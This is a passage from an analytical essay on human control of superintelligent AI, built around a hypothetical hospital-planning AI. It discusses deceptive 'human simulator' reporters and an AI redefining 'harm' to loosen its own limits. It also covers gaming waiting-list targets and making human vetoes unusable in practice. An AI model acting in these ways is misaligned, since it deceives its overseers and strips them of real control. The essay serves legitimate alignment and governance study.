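An AI can have the information needed to answer a question and still give a misleading answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond after a thief had taken it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions, to report what the AI represents.

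The AI's categories may be very different from a person's. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the AI records what is at every point in space. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would search those points for the diamond and give the human category that fits its position. Another reporter, the human simulator, would predict what a person would conclude from the video and give that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. People can supply reliable training answers only in those cases, so training on them may produce either reporter.

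The hospital AI could have the same fault. If the board asked whether a surgeon was on the ward on Tuesday night, a human simulator would give the answer an inspector would reach from the rota, even if the AI could infer from other data that the surgeon never arrived.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center tested remedies by looking for cases in which each would fail. One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator gets more complicated as the AI's model moves further from the human one, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the human simulator stays the same size. At some point the penalty starts to favour the simulator. If this is right, the remedy becomes less reliable as the AI gets further ahead of people, which is when they most need it.

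They thought other kinds of mismatch were more likely than one about physics. An AI might, for example, predict society from high-level principles that leave out what any individual believes or wants. They worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which people might not even recognise the AI's abstractions.

The center later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to pick among situations that would look the same to a person, so its answers would vary without being any more honest.

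Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training an AI to answer honestly can instead produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. An honest answer, as they define it, gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. Training can produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided that the evaluator would make some in other situations and the training method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn their pattern, every AI that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

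The first result shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback. But their theorem assumes that people and the AI share the same variables, so it doesn't address ontology mismatch. Without that assumption, they are unsure how to define the problem, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the AI's model doesn't contain.

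Other work has looked for partial solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that in use it might answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator it never had in training. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that an exact translation from the AI's features into people's own would remove a certain ambiguity in their feedback, but obtaining that translation is most of the problem.

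### A word that only machines understand

People could also try adding words for the AI's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines and people divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree. Researchers who find a pattern that tracks favourable and hostile reviews tend to call it "sentiment" and then assume it matches what people mean by the word. An invented name would remind them to check. It would also replace a long description, as the word "house" does. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that naming something is not the same as understanding it. The health authority's staff have had a name for Q, the quantity behind the hospital plan, from the start, and they still don't understand it.

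Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested invented words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added one new word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it. They trained it on 2,100 requests, each ending with an instruction to give the kind of answer named by the new word. Each request came with two answers, one with the intended quality and an ordinary one without it. One word was meant to produce answers a single sentence long. After training, using that word closed 98% of the gap in length between Gemma's usual answers and the single-sentence training examples.

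They then asked Gemma what its new words meant. They checked its explanations with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the invented word in a request with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

| Wording of the request | Share of the intended change, averaged over seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The invented word | 92% |
| A long description, based on Gemma's answers to twelve questions | 83% |
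| The best of Gemma's one-word synonyms | 39% |
| The first of Gemma's one-word synonyms | 25% |

In an earlier, informal version of the experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had taught Gemini the new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has a consistent effect on machines but seems, to people, unrelated to that effect. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering, and asking for a "tiny" one made it wrong more often.

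"Lack" may be less strange than it first seems, since someone who heard "a lack answer" might guess that the answer should leave things out. Both models also come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data. Only the models connect "lack" with brevity, but people already know the word and understand the concept, so this is a machine-only synonym rather than a machine-only concept.

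This is a problem for anyone who gives instructions in ordinary language, because a familiar word can affect an AI in ways the person using it doesn't expect. If the hospital AI had Gemma's quirk, a board that asked for an "unrivaled" summary of the ten-year plan might get a more flattering one without ever knowing why.

The result also shows a weakness in the fourth condition, which requires reports to keep their meaning when translated into human terms and back. Gemma's English word for its concept was "lack", and when the researchers fed that word back, much of the effect returned. The translation partly worked, but anyone who relied on the English word would have misunderstood the concept. So a test of an AI's reports needs a person to interpret them. For example, a planner could use the AI's description of a concept to predict decisions she hasn't seen. If another AI could make those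 predictions from the description and she couldn't, the description would contain information that only machines could use.

### Who decides what "harm" covers?

People often use words correctly without knowing exactly what they refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, roughly a large deciduous tree, yet he still referred to elms when he said "elm". He explained this by a division of linguistic labour in *Meaning and reference* (1973) and developed the idea further in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Some members of a community can recognise elms, and everyone else can use the word because they can rely on those members.

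This suggests that people may not need to understand an AI's categories to give it instructions. A hospital's board can tell its doctors to treat malignant tumours even if none of the board's members could identify one. If an AI becomes better than any pathologist at telling which tumours are malignant, the board can defer to the AI instead, and "malignant" will still refer to the same disease.

"Health" and "harm" are harder to hand over to the AI, because they depend partly on what people care about. Doctors can measure blood pressure precisely, but the measurement doesn't determine the level at which someone counts as ill. Suppose the AI can keep a patient free of pain with a drug that makes her sleep sixteen hours a day. It may know better than anyone what the drug will do to her, but she has at least as much authority as the AI on whether she is healthier, and better predictions wouldn't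 settle that question.

One response is to have the AI supply the facts and let people decide what counts as, for example, a disease. That seems right as a starting point, but the two tasks are not always easy to separate. If the AI discovers a state of the immune system that no doctor has described, and that slightly raises the risk of dying within twenty years, people have to decide whether to call it a disease. They depend on the AI to tell them that the state exists, how common it is and which of its effects are worth mentioning. The AI could therefore greatly influence the decision even if it left the decision to them.

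Deference to human experts also works partly because people can check it. A gardener who suspects that a nursery has sold him a beech as an elm can ask another botanist, and botanists gain nothing by changing what "elm" means. But if the hospital AI's instructions forbade it to cause harm and it also decided what harm was, it could lift a restriction on its own conduct by narrowing the word. Even without intending this, an AI rewarded for running efficient hospitals might gradually settle on a concept of harm that restricts it less often, as in the example of the elderly patients' falls. Asking a second AI would help only if it had not learned the same concept in the same way.

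### What could ants ask of people?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tests the idea of instructing a superintelligence by putting people in the AI's position. He imagines that ants have gained the power to make people serve them and, setting aside whether people would obey, asks what the ants could instruct people to do. Ants would have difficulty because people have options that ants have no concepts for, just as a superintelligent AI would have options that people have no concepts for.

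In one of his stories, the ants make people feel satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. People then farm anteaters, release them beside the colonies and kill them, usually in time. The ants could not have anticipated this because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Three of the later stories describe designs that might prevent this outcome.

The first allows people to take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus appears, people understand it and are allowed to lead infected ants away from the colony. But they are not allowed to make an antifungal, because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer doubts that the restriction would even be safe, since people could still lead ants towards anteaters to kill the anteaters at the last moment.

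In the second, certain things are sacred and everything else is permitted. People may not move or alter the Ant Hill, but they fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the sun ages, all to protect ants that don't know other planets exist. The ants might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different ant hills, but the design rules this out. It also commits a galaxy's resources to an idea the ants never had a chance to reconsider.

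The third design gives the decision to a council of people who infer what the ants would want if they understood what people understand. On the council's advice, engineers accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree about whether the ants would want this, and they can't ask the ants. There may be no correct answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. Conitzer thinks that if the council falls back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, that choice would reflect the council's view of what is good more than what the ants want.

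Conitzer offers several replies on behalf of researchers who work on designs like these. They may expect AI to be only somewhat beyond the best human experts, so that people could still contribute to decisions with great effort. He doubts this, partly because humans arrived so recently that it would be surprising if they were already near the limit of intelligence. He thinks it more plausible that the researchers are concerned with AI that is far superior in some respects but not all, which could be dangerous well before a true superintelligence exists. Or the AI might be intellectually superior but have no access to what it is like to be human, and people could keep supplying that information. He also accepts that some of the designs may be good enough, if their advocates admit what people would give up.

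He suggests that doing the job really well might require solving all the problems of philosophy, including whether there are facts about right and wrong that an AI could discover for itself. But he compares this to the hardest problems in computer science, for which researchers often find useful approximate solutions even after giving up on a fast, exact method.

The comparison with ants is too harsh in one respect, because people, unlike ants, can answer a question about something they have never encountered. The hospital AI could describe two futures for the valley in terms of journeys, waiting times and deaths, and ask the residents which they would prefer, even if it had used Q to find both. The AI would have more freedom than under the first design and would have to guess less than the council does. This approach would fail only for choices whose important consequences people could not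 understand in any terms.

### Applying the conditions to the hospital plan

The authority needs stable meanings only for the words in its own instructions and in the reports it receives. The AI can revise Q every week without breaking any of the first three conditions, as long as "patient safety", "emergency department" and "elderly resident" keep referring to the same things. This no longer holds if the authority writes Q into its rules, for instance by requiring the AI to keep Q below 40, because the board would have no way to notice if the meaning of Q changed.

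The board could test the first condition by having staff sort a file of past incidents by hand, then having the AI sort the same incidents after every update. The AI might recognise the file and treat it differently, so staff would need to keep adding new incidents. For the second condition, a panel of nurses, patients and relatives could rule on unforeseen cases, such as whether a ward counts as staffed if a doctor supervises it only by video.

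To test the third, the board could tighten the limit on travel times from 45 minutes to 40 in a simulation and see whether the AI moves services closer to people or just changes how it measures a journey. If the board has always used "elderly residents" to mean "residents over 75", it could also replace the first phrase with the second and check that the plan stays the same.

The authority would have the most trouble with the fourth condition. If the AI reports that a coastal hospital is unsafe because its staff are exhausted, a planner can test that explanation by using it to predict what the AI will do at other hospitals with exhausted staff. If the AI actually judged the hospital unsafe because Q is high, and "exhaustion" is only the nearest human word for Q, her predictions will sometimes fail. The board would then know that the explanation was inexact, but not what it had left out.

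### Freezing a meaning or agreeing to change it

The simplest way to prevent drift is to fix a definition and forbid the AI to alter it. The authority could define an emergency department as a building with a surgeon and a scanner available at all hours, which staff could easily check. But if ambulances began to carry scanners in the sixth year and surgeons could operate from a distance, the AI would have to keep buildings open that no longer helped anyone, much as Conitzer's imaginary people had to leave the Ant Hill where it was. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that being in control includes being able to keep setting and resetting goals, and a board that could not revise its own definitions would have lost some of that ability.

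Alternatively, the old definition could stay in force until the board approved a new one, and the AI would have to show what difference the change would make. For example, if the AI proposed reclassifying some falls as expected decline, it could present the patients' records from forty past falls that would no longer count as harm. The board could see that one patient was an 84-year-old who broke her hip on a wet floor, and reject the change without understanding why the new category was useful to the AI.

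If the AI proposed 50 revisions a year, each with 40 cases to review at 15 minutes a case, the review would take 500 hours, less than half of one person's year at six hours a day. With 5,000 revisions, it would take 50,000 hours and about 38 people. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should keep track of what their users want, warns that stated goals quickly go out of date but that asking people to endorse every change could burden them. It recommends a balance between relying on existing goals, updating them from new evidence and asking people. The authority could review only the revisions that affect words in its instructions, but if the AI decides which ones those are, the authority is deferring to it again. Staff would therefore need to check a random sample of the revisions the AI left out.

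Small changes can also add up to one that nobody would have approved. If each revision reclassified 2% of the cases that still had their original label, about a third of all cases would have changed after 20 revisions (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). The board should therefore compare each proposal with the original definition as well as the latest one. To make that possible, the AI must keep applying the original, perhaps by running part of its old model alongside the new one, which would take more computing power.

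This kind of consent lets people control what a word covers without understanding the framework behind the change, but only if examples can show them what the change would affect. If the AI could not describe a proposed change using cases the board understood, the board would not know what it was agreeing to. Keeping the old definition would then be safer, even though some patients might be worse off as a result.

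## How much understanding does control require?

Even if "patient safety" keeps its meaning, the health authority's board might not control the hospital plan. Its members could sign every proposal without being able to tell a good one from a bad one. How much they would have to understand to control the plan depends on what control is, and each of the main accounts of control requires people to understand something different.

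### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on affects what a weapon does, but may have too little information and too few options to control it. They propose two conditions:

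- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, tracking depends on whether the system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals. It doesn't require anyone to operate the system directly. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, adds that people far from the operation, such as regulators, can also exercise control. So the board could influence the plan by deciding that rural patients should count for more, even if no member could follow how the AI revised it.

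But the original definition also requires that the system respond "demonstrably and verifiably", so somebody has to recognise the response. If the AI moves two clinics after the board's decision, the members need to know enough about the valley to tell whether this helps rural patients, but they don't need to know what Q is.

Tracing requires understanding more directly. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the theory deliberately leaves open whether the responsible person must know only how the system typically behaves or also its inner logic. The authority's staff can predict patient transfers from Q, so they might meet the first standard, but nobody at the authority knows the system's inner logic.

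The first standard seems adequate in ordinary conditions, but it can fail in unusual ones. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona away from a crosswalk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that the vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The human test driver in the car could have known how it usually behaved without knowing that it might fail in this way. Kozlovski points out that naming the driver as the responsible person would not by itself satisfy the tracing condition, because that person also needs suitable training and a technical means of acting on the responsibility.

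Kozlovski also distinguishes being accountable, when others can fairly blame or punish a person, from being answerable, when the person can explain or justify what happened. The chair of the board could resign over a disastrous plan but still couldn't explain why Q had counted for more than waiting times. Blaming her might not even be fair, since blame usually requires that a person had some knowledge of what they were doing.

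### Does control include comprehension?

*Control Inversion* (2025), a paper by Anthony Aguirre, sets a higher standard. It says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

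Aguirre argues that people could not have this much control over a superintelligence, for three reasons. Control puts people in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even if the AI's aims matched theirs perfectly, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. And competition pushes developers to delegate more to AI and makes strong safeguards harder to maintain. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers built formally verified systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. But he says this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice.

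Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter about AI research, discusses an analogy for the gap in speed between people and a superintelligent AI. In it, a chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company has 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. Clark explains that she can lose control even if the company isn't hostile, because employees who can't keep waiting for her develop well-meaning procedures for getting around her. If she takes an hour to answer a question, they wait 50 hours.

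This problem is mostly about speed, as in Wiener's warning that criticism of a machine might come too late. The executive could understand every word of every report and still be unable to keep up. She might do better to reserve a few broad decisions for herself, though she would then have to trust the company with everything else. She experiences about a week for each of the company's years, which would be enough time to choose its aims and replace its managers, much as shareholders do at an annual meeting.

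Aguirre's list defines control to include comprehension. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates the two. It defines comprehension as people's ability to understand how an AI works and what it will do, and instruction as their ability to tell it what to do. Control is their ability to keep or regain control of a situation, especially when comprehension or instruction has failed. On this definition, an emergency stop is useful partly because people won't always understand the AI.

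If the definition of control includes comprehension, nobody can control an AI that nobody comprehends. That leaves open whether people could still use Aguirre's other four properties. They would need some understanding, if only to know when to stop the AI. But a nurse who sees that patients are getting the wrong drug can stop the AI without knowing why it chose that drug. She needs to understand its effects much more than its workings, at least when the effects show up soon enough to be reversed.

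### Setting goals and dealing with trouble

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a town that reliably gets the food it needs controls its food supply, even if it doesn't control every machine involved. The town can also lose that control without any AI gaining it, for example if software failures stop deliveries.

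To achieve a goal, people need a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off. Understanding matters most at the deciding stage. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates, because otherwise it can't predict the effects of its interventions.

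The loop also needs enough different responses to deal with what might go wrong. Ashby had called this the law of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose a hospital may receive 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 extra patients on a given day, and wants a bed for each without leaving any extra beds empty. If it can open any of those numbers of beds, it can always match demand. Now suppose it can open either no extra beds or 30. Even if it always knows how many patients are coming, the best it can do without leaving beds empty is this:

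| Extra patients | Beds opened | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 |

Six possible disturbances and two responses leave three different outcomes. More generally, if each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Better information wouldn't help this hospital, because it already knows the demand and needs only more responses.

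A board that can only approve or reject plans also has just two responses, but it doesn't have to deal with every disturbance itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a shepherd controlling a flock with the help of a dog, without controlling each sheep at every moment. Similarly, a delivery company controls when its parcels arrive, though its drivers decide how to drive. The hospital AI could use its own model of demand to open the right number of beds each morning, while the board decided how many patients it was acceptable to leave waiting.

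The board would still need to understand the AI well enough to predict how it would respond to instructions and rewards, even if the board no longer knew how to do the work itself. A delivery company that pays a bonus for early arrivals needs to know that drivers may speed to earn it. Similarly, a board that rewards short waiting lists needs to know that the AI could shorten them by discouraging doctors from referring patients.

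Adding human supervision doesn't always help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a person overseeing an assembly process that is too complex for them. They can't decide what to do, so they do nothing, and the process continues as if they weren't there. Tighter rules also have a drawback, because they give the AI fewer ways to respond. If an AI could open only 0 or 30 beds, the board could monitor it more easily, but on some days 20 patients would have no bed.

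### People already direct experts they don't understand

Ministers without medical training run health services, and patients consent to operations they couldn't perform. If these count as control, people may not need to understand a superintelligence's methods to control it.

Hardwig (1985) defends this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence*. He argues that it is rational for a layperson to believe an expert's claim if they have good reason to think the expert has done the necessary research, even if they could never understand the evidence. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

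Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

Hardwig thinks laypeople can raise objections but must usually let the experts decide whether these are any good. The main exception is when laypeople have reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. So the board may need to understand an adviser's record and motives more than the adviser's arguments. This is less reassuring when the adviser is an AI, since its motives may be as hard to understand as its arguments.

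Hardwig is also writing about beliefs for which there can be evidence. The AI may predict better than anyone how many births would become more dangerous if a maternity unit closed, but that doesn't mean the board should let it decide whether shorter waits elsewhere are worth that risk. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepts that public decision-makers can't avoid relying on experts. He doesn't think asking people to master every field is a satisfactory answer, but he warns that deference tends to close off debate. If the board treated the AI's recommendation as one more expert finding, its members might never discuss the risk to mothers.

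*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a good future with superintelligent AI, applies the idea of directing experts to a company whose experts are all AIs. The company's chief executive, Alice, can't understand the research its AI, SuperMind, is doing. A copy of SuperMind called Bob spends the night working out how to explain it to her. In the morning he shows her interactive models and changes them as she asks questions, and after a few hours they settle on decisions for her to make.

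The essay argues that Alice can be in control if she and Bob talk at the right level of abstraction. It contrasts her with the clients in a comedy sketch who ask an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. They should have discussed what they wanted to achieve, which they understood, and left the drawing to him. Similarly, Alice doesn't need to know how SuperMind gets its results, but she needs to know how they will affect things she recognises.

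Alice's control relies on much more than good explanations. The essay assumes that people have solved various technical and political problems, and that nearly all powerful AIs follow human instructions within laws set by an international institution. AIs from another company question Bob about his plans. A human liaison officer, Charlie, also talks to Bob, but the essay says Charlie could not catch an AI that intended to deceive him. If the AIs stopped cooperating, Alice's understanding wouldn't be enough to restore her control. The story makes a good case that someone could control an AI without understanding its methods, but the essay acknowledges that it does not explain how to bring that situation about.

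In an online essay, Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly built AI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week. Even a perfectly loyal AI would have to make many decisions alone, and Aguirre asks whether the fern is really in control.

A gardener may look after the fern very well, but it can't tell the gardener to stop. Alice is better off because she can notice results she dislikes and change her mind. The essay says that people must be able to make an AI stop doing something even when the AI is strongly convinced that they want it done. This is a useful test of whether they control the AI or merely benefit from its kindness.

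Even so, Bob decides what Alice hears about. If 1,000 things happened overnight and he had time to show her 20, his judgement would determine which 980 she missed. Human executives have this problem too, but an unhappy engineer or a journalist may tell them what their assistants left out.

### Which safeguards would work with AI advisers?

People who rely on human experts usually have safeguards. They share many concepts with the experts, can ask for a second opinion, and can hold an expert liable for serious mistakes.

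Shared concepts are the hardest of these to recreate. A surgeon can tell a patient that a stone is blocking a duct, and the patient can picture it. The hospital AI could describe the effects of its plan just as plainly, but there may be no plain way to describe Q. Teaching would help with concepts that people can learn in time, and semantic stability would keep the board's instructions meaningful. Neither would guarantee that the board understood the AI's reasons.

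Second opinions are easier to arrange, since the authority could hire AIs from several companies to examine each plan. Hardwig points out that people who check one expert by asking another are still relying on experts. But experts can test each other's arguments and expose bias or bad faith, and rival AIs might do the same.

Several AI auditors would help less if they made the same mistakes. Suppose each of three auditors misses 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time. If half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss a fault about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The staff could estimate the overlap by hiding faults in test plans and recording which auditors found them, but only for the kinds of fault that people already know how to make.

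Liability would partly work, because a court could make the firm that sells the AI pay injured patients, which would also give the firm a reason to test the AI more carefully. But the firm couldn't explain Q any better than the authority could, so patients might get compensation but no explanation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible for weapons they couldn't adequately control may be unfair and hard to enforce. A fine also wouldn't deter the AI the way the threat of losing a licence deters a surgeon. In Alice's world, developers deal with this by training AIs to like good feedback, but the essay assumes that such training works.

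*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt the comparison with human experts. Earlier authorities had limited advantages over the people they governed and remained part of the same society, whereas a superintelligence might be immune to social pressure. The paper also predicts that human institutions will gradually lose their role as the AI proves better at more and more problems. This could happen even if the AI never resisted the board. If the board overruled it ten times and was wrong nine times, its members would have good reason to stop, and they might then fail to overrule the AI the next time it was wrong.

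### What the board has to understand

For most decisions, people can direct an AI without understanding its method if they understand four other things. The hospital board would need to know:

- its aims, such as whether shorter waits matter more than shorter journeys;
- the limits on what the AI may do, such as never leaving a ward with fewer than two nurses;
- the stakes, including who would suffer if the plan failed and whether anyone could undo the damage;
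- how to stop the AI, and what would happen to patients afterwards.

Sometimes people would object to the AI's method itself. If a board asks an AI to shorten a patient waiting list, the AI might make the booking form so long that confused patients give up. The figures would meet the board's aim, and the board might not have thought to forbid this method. The board therefore needs to know what the AI does to people, even if it can't follow the AI's reasoning.

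How much harm a failure could do can also depend on the AI's method. If the AI allocates beds using Q, and Q stops tracking patients' needs in a new kind of epidemic, the plan could fail at every hospital at once. The board can't estimate that risk without knowing something about what Q measures. It could keep some beds outside the AI's plan as a precaution, but it would have to guess how many.

To stop an AI safely, people need to know how to manage without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may be entitled to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to keep essential services going. Suppose a hospital authority's AI makes 200 planning decisions a day, each of which would take a human planner two hours. If planners worked six hours a day, the authority would need 67 of them to replace the AI. If it had kept only ten, they could make 30 decisions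 a day and would have to know which 30 couldn't wait. This takes practical knowledge of hospitals, which staff may lose if the AI does all the planning.

Some decisions can't be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI systems that take consequential and irreversible actions. The board could cancel the closure of a maternity unit a year later, but by then the midwives might have taken jobs elsewhere. The board would therefore need to understand the stakes before approving the closure.

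### Veto and direction

The board can control the AI by veto, accepting or rejecting its plans, or by direction, telling it what to aim for and checking whether its plans change accordingly. A veto requires less understanding, because the members only have to recognise a plan they can't accept. They can block an obvious disaster this way, but they have little influence over which plan they get.

Suppose one in 500 feasible plans would satisfy the board, and the AI proposes plans at random. The board would need 500 votes on average to find one it liked, which would take about 42 years at one vote a month. A superintelligent AI would presumably learn what the board accepts and get a plan approved much sooner. But if 40 plans were acceptable, the AI would decide which of them the board saw, and the board might never hear about the other 39.

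A veto is also weaker when refusing would do serious harm. If the old plan expires in March and hospitals can't open without a new one, the board may have to approve one it dislikes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a capable AI could have a reason to make people less likely to use a veto, until they still had the right to veto but could never use it in practice.

With direction, the board could say that the plan puts too much of the burden on elderly people in the valley. The AI might then offer a weekly clinic there and report that it would add two days to the average wait elsewhere. The members could ask for a version that added less to the wait, or decide that two days was too much. Their own reasons would shape the plan, as the tracking condition requires, though they would have to understand the alternatives well enough to compare them.

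Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out one best option, which is a problem for both tracking and tracing. If closing either of two maternity units would serve the board's aims equally well, the AI could respond correctly to every reason it had been given and still choose which town lost its unit. The board could keep that choice by requiring the AI to report nearly equal options that affect different people. Its members would then have to choose between the towns and explain their choice to the residents.

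Direction is also a better use of limited time. Two hundred decisions a day over 220 working days is 44,000 a year. A board that meets for four hours a month has 48 hours a year, or about four seconds per decision, so it couldn't meaningfully approve them one by one. It could instead spend each meeting on one question about aims or limits, such as how far an elderly patient should have to travel, and use its veto only when a plan crossed one of those limits. Four hours is a reasonable time to discuss journeys in the valley, provided the AI has described the choices in terms the members understand.

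## Can people take part in decisions they cannot follow?

Most of the 1.2 million people who live under the hospital plan will never meet the board. A woman in the valley might learn from a letter that her clinic is closing. The board may have set the AI's aims, compared the alternatives and stayed in control throughout, but she had no chance to argue with the decision, and nobody can tell her why Q counted against her clinic.

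Her complaint is about legitimacy, meaning a public body's right to impose decisions on people, as distinct from its power to do so. A government can control its AI and still lack legitimacy if the people affected by its decisions have no part in making them.

### Danaher's argument

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He does not mean that machines seize power. His argument is short:

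1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. That reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He separates this problem, which he calls opacity, from the worry that governments and companies collect data in secret.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to show how opacity can develop gradually. An algorithm assigns each product to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they need the algorithm to find anything. He fears that governments will likewise begin with systems that people can follow and come to depend on ones they can't.

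He thinks knowing a system's purpose is not enough for legitimacy. If an algorithm selects whose taxes to audit, people must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though they don't need the finest detail. The hospital plan doesn't meet this requirement, because residents can't scrutinise Q.

### Do good results make up for opacity?

People who judge a procedure only by its results would dispute the first premise. They would call the AI's plan more legitimate if it saved more lives than any plan people can follow. Others judge a procedure by how it treats people, for example by whether those affected can understand it and contribute. Danaher thinks either view leads to odd conclusions by itself. The first could justify cruelty to a witness if it produced more accurate evidence, and the second could justify a respectful procedure that clearly led to bad decisions. He counts both results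 and how people are treated, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other.

That seems right. If the best plan that people could follow led to 40 more deaths a year than the plan based on Q, few residents would think that being able to follow it justified the deaths. If it only added two days to the wait for a routine appointment, many might prefer the plan they could argue with.

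But somebody has to know that the results are better, and the authority never sees how the plans it rejects would have turned out. People also disagree about which results are good, and public participation is partly a way to settle that disagreement.

A decision can be legitimate without a reason behind it. If a school has 30 places for 90 equally eligible children and draws lots, nobody can say why one child got a place and another didn't. Parents can accept the result because they understand the draw and know that nothing about their child counted against them. In the hospital case, something about the valley did count against it, and the residents can't find out whether it should have.

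Residents could also vote on whether to use an opaque AI. They could understand that choice if they knew the AI's record, which matters it would decide and how to end the arrangement. The vote would make the AI's role more legitimate, but a majority in the towns could impose it on the valley. Later voters would also need a real chance to reverse the decision.

The second premise compares algorithms with human officials, whose decisions can also be opaque. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated systems could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but does not fully endorse it, because designers can build the same biases into software.

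In *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala uses the title phrase for the condition in which the most consequential public decisions come from processes that no one can fully explain. He accepts that government has never been fully transparent, but he thinks this new opacity is worse. People can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and, with enough persistence, overturn it, he argues, whereas an algorithm that makes millions of decisions a day is too fast for them to do so.

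If a system makes one million decisions a day, people appeal against 1% of them and each appeal takes an hour, about 1,700 officials would each have to spend six hours a day hearing appeals. An agency whose staff made the same decisions might face as many appeals, but it would already employ people who could hear them.

### What does someone need to know to contest a decision?

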